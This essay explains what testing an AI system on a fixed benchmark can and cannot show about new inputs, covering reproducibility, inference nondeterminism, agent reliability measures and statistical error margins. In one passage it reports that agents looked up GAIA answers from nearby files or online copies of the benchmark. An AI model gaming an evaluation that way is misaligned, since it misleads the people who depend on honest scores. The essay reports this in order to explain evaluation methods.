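# What testing an AI system on a fixed dataset can and cannot show about its behaviour on new inputs

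## Testing on fixed data and the argument built on it

To evaluate an AI system on a fixed dataset, a tester picks a set of inputs in advance, runs the system on them and scores the outputs by a fixed rule. When many groups use the same inputs and rule to compare their systems, the test is called a benchmark. The practice owes much to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had spent years funding machine translation and computer vision research that promised a lot, and had trouble telling whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s, the agency turned to narrow, concrete problems, with public data for building systems and unseen data for scoring them (Freiesleben and Zezulka, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). This kind of testing is now the main way to evaluate machine learning.

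The scores are also widely used outside research. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), who reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarks in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, point out that companies use the scores to market new models. The EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in checking the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* that scores increasingly inform decisions about which model to deploy. The answers to the test questions are already known, so people who use the scores in these ways care about inputs nobody has tried yet, and they read the score as a sign of how the system will behave on them.

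Testing on a fixed dataset is one of several ways to evaluate an AI system. NIST, the US standards institute, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that such tests are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but that they cannot meet every objective an evaluator may have.

### The parts of an evaluation

An invented example will recur throughout. A retailer has an assistant, built on a large language model, that decides refund requests. The retailer tests it on 1,000 past requests, and it gets 980 right. A second run on the same requests gives the same score. The retailer now wants the assistant to decide new requests, of which 50,000 arrive each month.

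An item is one test input together with the rule for scoring the output. Here, that means a past request and the decision that counts as right. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's free software framework for running evaluations, a dataset is typically a table with a column of inputs and a column of targets. In one sample, the input is a short story in which Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, followed by the question of where she will look for it, and the target is "pantry".

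The system under test includes the model, the prompt around each input, any tools the model can call, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries that run the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. The libraries gave models different instructions and used default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. On this simple test, Epoch AI could not distinguish the effect of these differences from chance. Such choices matter more for agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, changing the software that runs the agent moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

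Even the computer a model runs on can count as part of the system being tested. Anthropic ran one Claude model on one set of programming tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and varied only the computing resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the tightest ones. On one task, some models installed a large collection of software first, and under tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. The refund assistant's 980 is likewise a result for the combination of model version, prompt, access to order records and settings that was tested.

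The details of the scoring rule can matter as much as the items. ImageNet, for years the leading benchmark for image recognition, allowed five guesses per picture and gave full marks if one matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", for which the answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis describes a harsher rule for 657 office-automation tasks in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model gets credit for the share of objectives it completes, but nothing if it breaks a single guardrail. A model that completes nine objectives out of ten therefore scores 90% if it broke no guardrail and zero if it did. The retailer's rule, which marks each answer right or wrong, gives a mistaken refusal over a pair of socks the same weight as a mistaken payout on a television.

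Finally, the tester combines the item scores into one number, usually by taking the mean. If $s_i$ is 1 when the system gets item $i$ right and 0 when it does not, the score on $n$ items is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i,$$

which for the refund assistant is 980/1,000, or 0.98. The mean is a choice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its *Best Practice* document to use mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. A retailer worried about fraud might want to know the largest sum the assistant wrongly paid out, and 0.98 does not contain that information.

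### Where the inputs come from

The source of the test items is called the test distribution, $Q$, and the source of the inputs the system receives in use is called the deployment distribution, $P$. A distribution here means a supply of inputs together with how often each kind occurs. For the retailer, $Q$ is the archive of past requests, with its particular mixture of late parcels, wrong sizes and broken goods. $P$ is what customers will send once the assistant is in use, which may include complaints about products that did not exist when the archive closed, or messages from people who have realised that a machine is reading them.

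Any difference between $Q$ and $P$ is a distribution shift. Evaluators try to keep it small. The International Network asks them to make test conditions reflect the conditions of use as far as is practical, so a test of a customer-facing product should match real customer use in prompt format, style of interaction and difficulty. The score does not measure how well they have done this. Anyone who infers behaviour on $P$ from behaviour on $Q$ has to state a premise that connects the two, called a linking assumption, and find evidence for it.

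### The argument in steps

The retailer's reasoning, from 980 out of 1,000 to an assistant that nobody needs to watch, feels like one short move. Written out, it has seven steps:

1. The system gives the same results whenever the retailer runs it on the same data.
2. Its score on those data is high.
3. New inputs resemble the data.
4. So its score on new inputs will be high.
5. So its outputs are predictable.
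6. So people can control its outputs.
7. So the retailer can assure its customers of the outcomes.

There is a good reason to go through these one at a time. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a benchmark result rarely reaches a consequential claim in a single step, and that support for each link in a chain does not add up to support for the chain. In symbols, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences presented as adjacent and $\mathrm{Warr}$ means "has enough evidence behind it for the use in hand",

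$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1).$$

Reynolds works with legal research. A benchmark may show that a bare model answers questions well when given the relevant text. A law firm may separately find that memos turn out well when the model has a search tool and lawyers review the drafts. Both findings can be sound without the first being a premise of the second, because they concern different objects and different cases, and only the phrase "legal work" connects them. The words "same", "resemble" and "predictable" could connect separate findings in a similar way in the retailer's argument.

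Reynolds also borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined before some time $t$ was green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before $t$ and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds not examined before $t$. Test results raise the same problem. The 980 right answers are equally consistent with "the assistant decides refund requests well" and "the assistant decides requests like those in this archive well", and another thousand items from the archive might not distinguish between them.

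Each of the later sections tests one step of the argument.

### What kind of claim

The steps end in different kinds of statement, and much confusion about benchmarks comes from mistaking one kind for another. We write $s(x)$ for the probability that the assistant gets input $x$ right.

| The claim is about | For the refund assistant | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| these items | It gets 980 of these 1,000 requests right. | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(x_i)$ is high |
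| the average over a population | It will get about 98% of new requests right. | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[s(x)]$ is high |
| one future input | It will decide this customer's request about a cracked kettle correctly. | $s(x)$ is high for this $x$ |
| every input | It will never pay a refund that the policy forbids, whatever the message. | $s(x) = 1$ for all $x$ |
| what a user can make the system do | A supervisor can get it to give whichever decision she wants on any request. | for each output $y$ in a stated set, the user has some means of bringing $y$ about |

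NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for evaluation, names the top two rows. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has a larger margin of error (the confidence interval) because the evaluator could have picked other questions. Many evaluators publish scores without saying which of the two they mean. Because NIST's wider population still consists of questions like those in the benchmark, generalised accuracy is the average over $Q$, whereas the retailer wants the average over $P$.

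A claim of one kind can be true while a claim of another kind is false. Suppose the assistant will get 98% of new requests right. At 50,000 requests a month, it will make about 1,000 wrong decisions, so the claim about every input is false. The claim about the cracked kettle could still be true or false, because the assistant might fail on one request in fifty at random, or it might fail on every request that mentions a kettle. An assistant could also decide every ordinary request correctly and still ignore the supervisor's instructions.

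Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general relation as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where the measurement $M$ and assumptions $A$ together yield the inference $I$. A more ambitious inference needs more assumptions. $A$ is close to empty only when $I$ is a report of what happened on these items, on this occasion.

### Every input

Unlike other claims, a claim about every input is one where logic alone determines when a test is enough to prove it. If the test leaves out at least one input, two systems could give identical outputs on everything in the test while one is right on the missing input and the other is wrong. Both would get the same score, so the score cannot prove that a system is right everywhere. The test must include every input, and even then it is enough only if the system always gives the same output for the same input.

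For some programs this is easy. A function that takes two bytes has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs, and at a thousand tests a second a computer gets through them in just over a minute. Language models are another matter. They read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the number of possible 20-token prompts is

$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}.$$

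Testing every 20-token prompt at a billion tests a second would take about $3 \times 10^{83}$ years. Most of those prompts are gibberish that no customer would send. But even if only ten tokens in the vocabulary made sense at each position, testing the remaining $10^{20}$ prompts at the same speed would take about 3,000 years. Many refund requests are also longer than 20 tokens.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972), about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are $2^{54}$ such pairs, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but Dijkstra argued that every one had to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones the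 machine would have to do. Similarly, the retailer doesn't know in advance which requests will arrive next month.

This led Dijkstra to the remark, which people still repeat, that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes that this is too strong if taken literally, since a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by testing them all. The first half of the remark holds without exception, because a single wrong answer refutes a claim about every input. The refund test produced 20 wrong answers. If it had produced none, the result would have carried some weight as evidence, but it would not have been a proof.

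Dijkstra said this limit holds as long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, feeding in inputs and checking what comes out. His remedy was to build programs whose structure people can reason about, because such reasoning makes it possible to prove something about inputs nobody has tried.

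## What a reproducible result shows, and what it does not

The retailer's argument begins with a repeated result: the refund assistant got 980 of the 1,000 requests right on both runs. An evaluation is reproducible when running it again gives the same result. But "result" can mean several things, and people call an evaluation reproducible in at least four different situations:

- The outputs are identical. The assistant writes the same reply to every request, word for word, on both runs.
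- The verdict on each item is the same. The wording may change, but the assistant gets the same 980 requests right and the same 20 wrong.
- The overall score is the same. The assistant gets 980 right each time, though perhaps not the same 980.
- A new test gives a similar score. Another team collects its own refund requests, writes its own answer key, and also finds that about 98% of the decisions are right.

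If two runs produce identical outputs, they get identical verdicts and therefore the same score, provided the scoring rule always gives the same output the same mark. But two runs can also get the same score with different verdicts, or the same verdicts with different outputs. Suppose the assistant had a 2% chance of failing on each request, independently on every run. Two runs could both score 980 with hardly any failures in common, so that about 40 different requests failed at least once. The retailer knows only that its two scores match. It could learn much more by comparing the two lists of failures, which would take a few minutes.

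A reproducible score does not imply a similar score on a new test. Suppose a programmer replaces the assistant with a table that stores the 1,000 test requests and a decision for each, 980 of them correct. The table gets the same score on every run, but it has no decision for any other request. Rerunning the original test cannot show whether a score carries over, so somebody has to build a new one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) includes such a test for CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the computations in scientific papers. Accuracy reached its ceiling on both the original benchmark and a version made to differ from it.

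### Why language models vary at temperature zero

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. Even at this setting, most commercial services don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

Part of it is how computers store numbers. A floating-point number keeps a limited count of significant digits, so additions involve rounding and their order matters:

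$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

In floating-point arithmetic, the order of addition can change the total, because a number as small as 0.1 is lost when it is added to $10^{20}$. Adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

The order of the additions changes between runs because the batch changes. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together, and the size of the group affects how the software splits up its sums. The numbers behind one customer's request are therefore added in one order at a quiet moment and in another at a busy one. The server would give exactly the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what the other users send. A common explanation for the changing order is that graphics chips do many additions at once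 and add the results in whatever order they finish. He found that this plays no part in the usual calculations of a language model. A chip that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times gives results that match to the last bit.

These differences are tiny, and usually the most probable token stays the same. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can swap them. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two texts can then diverge. He gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". A grader checking only his city of birth would have scored all 1,000 answers the same,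 since Queens is part of New York City.

He rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With this software, all 1,000 answers were identical. It was slower than the standard software, which took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests to a smaller model. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how SGLang, a program for running language models, had built on the method.

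The guarantee covers one combination of hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips, or the batch size, can significantly change the responses. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, are the most affected. A rounding difference in an early token can change the chain of thought and, in the end, the accuracy score. A retailer that rents its model from a provider may not know when the provider changes chips.

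### Repeatable but unpredictable

A deterministic assistant always gives the same output for the same input. Even if the retailer obtained one, it might not be able to predict what the assistant would do with a new request.

A cryptographic hash function is an extreme case of a system whose output is reproducible but doesn't help predict its output on new inputs. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns any text into 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba on every computer and every run. The hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Someone who had studied a million texts and their hashes would know of no way, short of running the function, to guess the first character of the next hash with better odds than one in 16.

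An assistant could decide every request correctly except when the hash of the customer's message is divisible by 50. It would score about 98% and fail on the same test items every time. The retailer could not use those results to predict which of next month's requests it would get wrong. Real models are much less erratic, and people can predict some of their individual failures, but they need evidence other than repeated runs of the test to do so.

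Conversely, nobody can predict how the next toss of a fair coin will land, but 10,000 tosses give close to 5,000 heads.

### Two agents with the same score

Averages can be equally steady when an agent's behaviour on each task is not. Agent A always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task, on every attempt. Both score 70% on average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference with a formula for consistency. If $p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed, and there are $T$ tasks, then

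$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2.$$

For A, every $p_t$ is 1 or 0, so every term and the mean are 1. For B, every term is $(2 \times 0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.16$. A coin-flipping agent with $p_t = 0.5$ throughout would get 0.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on one run | 70% | 70% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 70 | almost 100 |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 70 | about 17 |

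The last row for B comes from $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. Researchers write the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts as pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed as pass^k.

B's score does vary a little, typically by four or five points between runs on 100 tasks. A larger test makes the score more reproducible, so on 10,000 tasks it would vary by less than half a point, but B would be just as erratic on each task.

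Which agent is better depends on the job. For a programming task with an automatic check, B is very useful because it can try again until the check passes. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's refund agent that approves a request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. Customers with identical cases would get different answers, and the airline could end up in court. With an agent like A, the airline could find the kinds of request that fail and send those requests to its staff.

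Evaluators have to estimate these quantities from a few runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $N$ runs, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the unbiased estimate of pass@k as

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

With three successes in five runs and $k = 2$, this is 0.9, because one of the ten possible pairs of runs contains no success. The consistency formula overestimates consistency when $p_t$ comes from only a few runs, because a short streak of good or bad luck can look like consistency. Over five runs, B would average about 0.33 instead of 0.16, and the coin-flipper would average 0.2 instead of 0.

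### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues applied this formula and eleven other measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they divided reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still performs well when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence predicts its success. Safety, defined narrowly, is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

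They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Tau-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, cancellations and changes to bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every instruction. In another test, tools failed with a probability of 0.2, and in a further one the names and formats of the data changed. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model checked the records for broken rules. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, gives the scores, where 1 is always best:

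| Dimension | Measure | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | same success or failure on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| Robustness | accuracy kept under paraphrase | 0.76–0.96 |
| | accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Predictability | stated confidence matches success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | higher confidence on successes than on failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
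| Safety | share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |

The main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over these 24 months. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA.

Consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, which means that two runs picked at random disagree about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Consistency also varies with the kind of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's consistency, averaged over several measures, is 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84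 on the other.

The retailer most needs to copy the paraphrase test. An agent that can act on "cancel my subscription" should also be able to act on "end my plan", and rerunning a fixed set of requests never tests a second wording. Most of the newest models lost little accuracy under paraphrase on tau-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does limited damage on tau-bench because the agent has few possible actions, whereas on the open web it can start a completely different search.

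Agents coped well when tools failed, and most scores were near the maximum, but *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives reason for caution about that result. In its tests, as the rate of tool failures rose from 0 to 0.6, agents solved about as many tasks at least once in three attempts, but far fewer all three times.

Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates. Agents improved less at identifying which tasks they had failed, and some of the newest models got worse at it on GAIA. Newer models also broke fewer rules on tau-bench. The most common violation across all models was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund or a charge.

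### How far to trust these measures

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It rose slowly partly because robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, which left a third of the score little room to improve. Predictability varied widely, from 0.43 to 0.84. The case for a lag is strongest for consistency, which ranged only from 0.69 to 0.84.

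Consistency also has to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate of the 15 agents, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest score for repeating its successes and failures. An agent that is right 98% of the time also has a true consistency of at least 0.92, however randomly its errors fall. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable by definition, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

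A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected to the equal weights because a bank would care more about broken rules than about varying costs. The reviewer also asked whether some measures overlap and are counted twice, and pointed out that the safety scores rely on an AI judge whose reliability is uncertain. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps the measures separate and recommends setting a minimum for each before testing starts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory: whether they can recover from failures and whether people can govern them.

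In the essay *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that reliability may still be improving fast, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Repeated runs on newer models

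Later in 2026, Li, Ko and colleagues gave 18 newer models 507 business tasks, including retail refunds, and ran each task 20 times (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026). A program played the customer, and the scoring checked whether the company's records ended up in the right state. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. An agent like B with the same average would solve only about 0.03% of the tasks all 20 times ($0.665^{20}$), so Claude Opus 5 is much closer to agent A, with a large set of tasks it gets right every time. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to B. It succeeded on 51.7% of attempts and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can also differ between attempts.

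Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times each on 108 professional tasks. They excluded runs that failed because of the test equipment. Depending on the agent, the result for 18% to 46% of tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail from one run to the next.

A model can be more consistent on some kinds of task than on others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, has separate groups of tasks labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra either solved each task on all three attempts or failed it on all three. Claude Sonnet 5 was also more consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash was perfectly consistent on the 18 "divert" tasks, but only because it failed all of them on every attempt.

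### What reproducibility does secure

Rerunning a test helps an evaluator tell a real difference from chance. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555. One run cannot establish so narrow a lead, so the developers ran two more full rounds to check the order. Reproducibility also helps when the retailer edits its assistant's prompt. If the assistant gives identical outputs for identical inputs, any change in the score after the edit comes from the edit and not from server load.

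Reproducible work also lets other people check the figure. The consistency formula in the preprint by Rabanser and colleagues mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the published version has the correct formula. The team later audited its own software and found that agents could reach the GAIA answers, for example in a file stored next to the task or in copies of the benchmark online. An agent that looks up the answers can get the same high score on every run. The team found this problem by examining how the agents got their answers, which a rerun alone would not have shown.

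The retailer's second run is useful in the same limited way. The run makes it less likely that 980 was a lucky result, and an auditor can repeat the test if the retailer keeps the requests, answer key and settings. But if the answer key wrongly marks ten refusals as correct, the auditor's results will contain the same ten errors.

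## New inputs from the same source as the test data

Suppose the retailer's archive holds half a million past requests, a computer picked the 1,000 test requests from it at random, and nobody used those 1,000 to build or adjust the assistant. The retailer can then use the 98% score to estimate how the assistant would do across the whole archive, including requests it never tested, and can use probability theory to put a limit on the likely error. A fixed test alone supports no stronger conclusion about untested inputs. Even this conclusion holds only if the test items were drawn independently from the source and nobody fitted the system to them.

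### How far off a score can be

Let $\mu$ be the assistant's average accuracy over the archive, which is its generalised accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that the score on $n$ random items misses $\mu$ by $t$ or more:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{A}-\mu| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives the margin at 95% confidence:

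$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.689}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.043.$$

The assistant's accuracy over the archive is therefore within 4.3 percentage points of 98%, so at least 93.7%. The margin depends only on the confidence level and the number of test items, not on the size of the archive or the complexity of the system. A ten-line program and a model with a trillion parameters get the same margin, because once the system is fixed, its answer to each item in the archive is either right or wrong, and how it reached that answer doesn't affect the odds of the item being picked for the test.

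Hoeffding's margin is wide because it holds for any scores between 0 and 1, including partial credit, and for any true average. Right-or-wrong scores vary much less when the average is close to 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval takes advantage of this. Its lower end, $p_L$, is the accuracy at which a system would have only a 2.5% chance of getting 980 or more right:

$$\sum_{i=980}^{1000}\binom{1000}{i}\,p_L^{\,i}\,(1-p_L)^{1000-i} = 0.025.$$

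The upper end of the interval is the accuracy at which the chance of getting 980 or fewer right is 2.5%. For the refund assistant, the interval runs from 96.9% to 98.8%.

If next month's 50,000 requests came from the same source, the best estimate would be 1,000 wrong decisions, but the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 610 to 1,540. Hoeffding's margin gives an upper limit of 3,150. The retailer should probably plan for 1,500 if it has to hire people to deal with the complaints.

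Many evaluators use a simpler interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 times $\sqrt{\hat{A}(1-\hat{A})/n}$. It relies on the fact that averages of many independent draws roughly follow a bell curve (the central limit theorem). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this works for thousands of items but not for tens or a few hundred. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations of systems whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items per evaluation, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a system gets every item right, the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, as if there were no uncertainty about the system's accuracy.

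Suppose the retailer had tested only 50 requests and the assistant got 49 right. The simple interval would run from 94.1% to an impossible 101.9%. The Wilson interval, one of two that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 89.5% to 99.6%. They find the Clopper-Pearson interval safe but wider than necessary. With 1,000 items the choice of interval hardly matters, since Wilson's method gives 96.9% to 98.7%. But many newer benchmarks are small because good items are expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts, cost an estimated $2 million.

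### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Most benchmarks include every question that somebody wrote or collected for them, so the questions are not a sample from a larger archive. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating them as if they were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population. This assumption lets us calculate a margin of error for generalised accuracy, but the population is hypothetical, so nobody can check whether the questions are a fair sample of it.

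Given this assumption, the uncertainty in a score has two parts. Let $p$ be the system's chance of getting an item right, which varies from item to item. If the system attempts each of $n$ items $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right).$$

The first term comes from which items were chosen for the test, and the second from luck on each attempt. Both terms affect an estimate of generalised accuracy, but only the second affects an estimate of benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's items are fixed. The two agents in the previous section illustrate the difference. Agent A always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks, while agent B has a 70% chance of solving each one.

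| 95% margin, in percentage points | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one run | 0 | 9 |
| Generalised accuracy, one run | 9 | 9 |
| Benchmark accuracy, five runs | 0 | 4 |
| Generalised accuracy, five runs | 9 | 4 |

Rerunning the test makes B's score more precise in both senses, but it doesn't make A's any more precise, because only new tasks would show whether A's 70 were a lucky selection. The refund assistant is like A if it made the same 20 mistakes on both runs.

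Setting the temperature to zero doesn't avoid this. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model's answers no longer vary between runs, so it is either always right or always wrong on each question. Its chance of being right therefore varies more from question to question, and the smallest variance that repeated runs can reach triples.

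*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as report AI 800-3, compares ways of calculating these margins. The comparison uses simulated data and the results of 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of knowledge). The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by $\sqrt{n}$, gives a valid margin for generalised accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. One model is then reliably better on the benchmark's questions, but the order might reverse on another set of similar questions.

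Keller and colleagues also tried generalised linear mixed models, a standard technique in other sciences that AI evaluators seldom use. In its simplest form, such a model gives each AI system $j$ an ability $a_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $d_i$, and relates them to the chance of a right answer:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i, \qquad d_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\tau^2).$$

A system with ability 2 has an 88% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the systems' answers. It then calculates generalised accuracy by averaging the chance of a correct answer over the whole bell curve of difficulties, which stands for the questions nobody wrote. On GPQA-Diamond, this gave much the same accuracies as the usual method, with narrower margins of error. Those margins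 depend on extra assumptions and may be wrong if, for instance, the real difficulties don't follow a bell curve. NIST says the method provides some ways to check these assumptions.

It also shows where a score's uncertainty comes from. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about a table of penguins and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the penguin problems differed more between questions and less between attempts at the same question. Adding questions is therefore the better way to make the penguin score more precise, whereas repeated attempts would help more on the logic task.

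Judging by eye whether new items resemble the old ones can be unreliable. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that the question writers assigned to each question was only weakly related to its difficulty for the 22 models. New refund requests that look as hard as the archived ones to the retailer's staff might be harder or easier for the assistant.

### Items that come in groups

The calculations so far treat each item as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the retailer's 1,000 requests are about 100 delayed shipments, with ten customers complaining about each. If the assistant misreads the rules for one shipment, it will probably get several of the ten requests about it wrong.

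Survey statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 when items in a group are no more alike than items from different groups, and 1 when every item in a group has the same result. With groups of $m$ items, the variance of the score increases by a factor known as the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

For $m = 10$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the retailer's 1,000 requests are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. If $\rho$ were 1, they would be equivalent to 100.

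Real benchmarks can lose more precision than this. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that the correct margin of error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. The full set therefore gives about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems translated into ten languages, the correct margin was almost twice the naive one.

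Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing test problems from fewer sources, using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of a school mathematics problem from one template. A small language model attempted thousands of problems, from which Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100. Scores typically varied by 2.65 percentage points between tests when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.24 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval was about as wide as with 100, but it contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between results on problems from the same template ($\rho$) was about 0.74, so a second variant of a problem provided little new information. For SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software projects, $\rho$ was only about 0.04.

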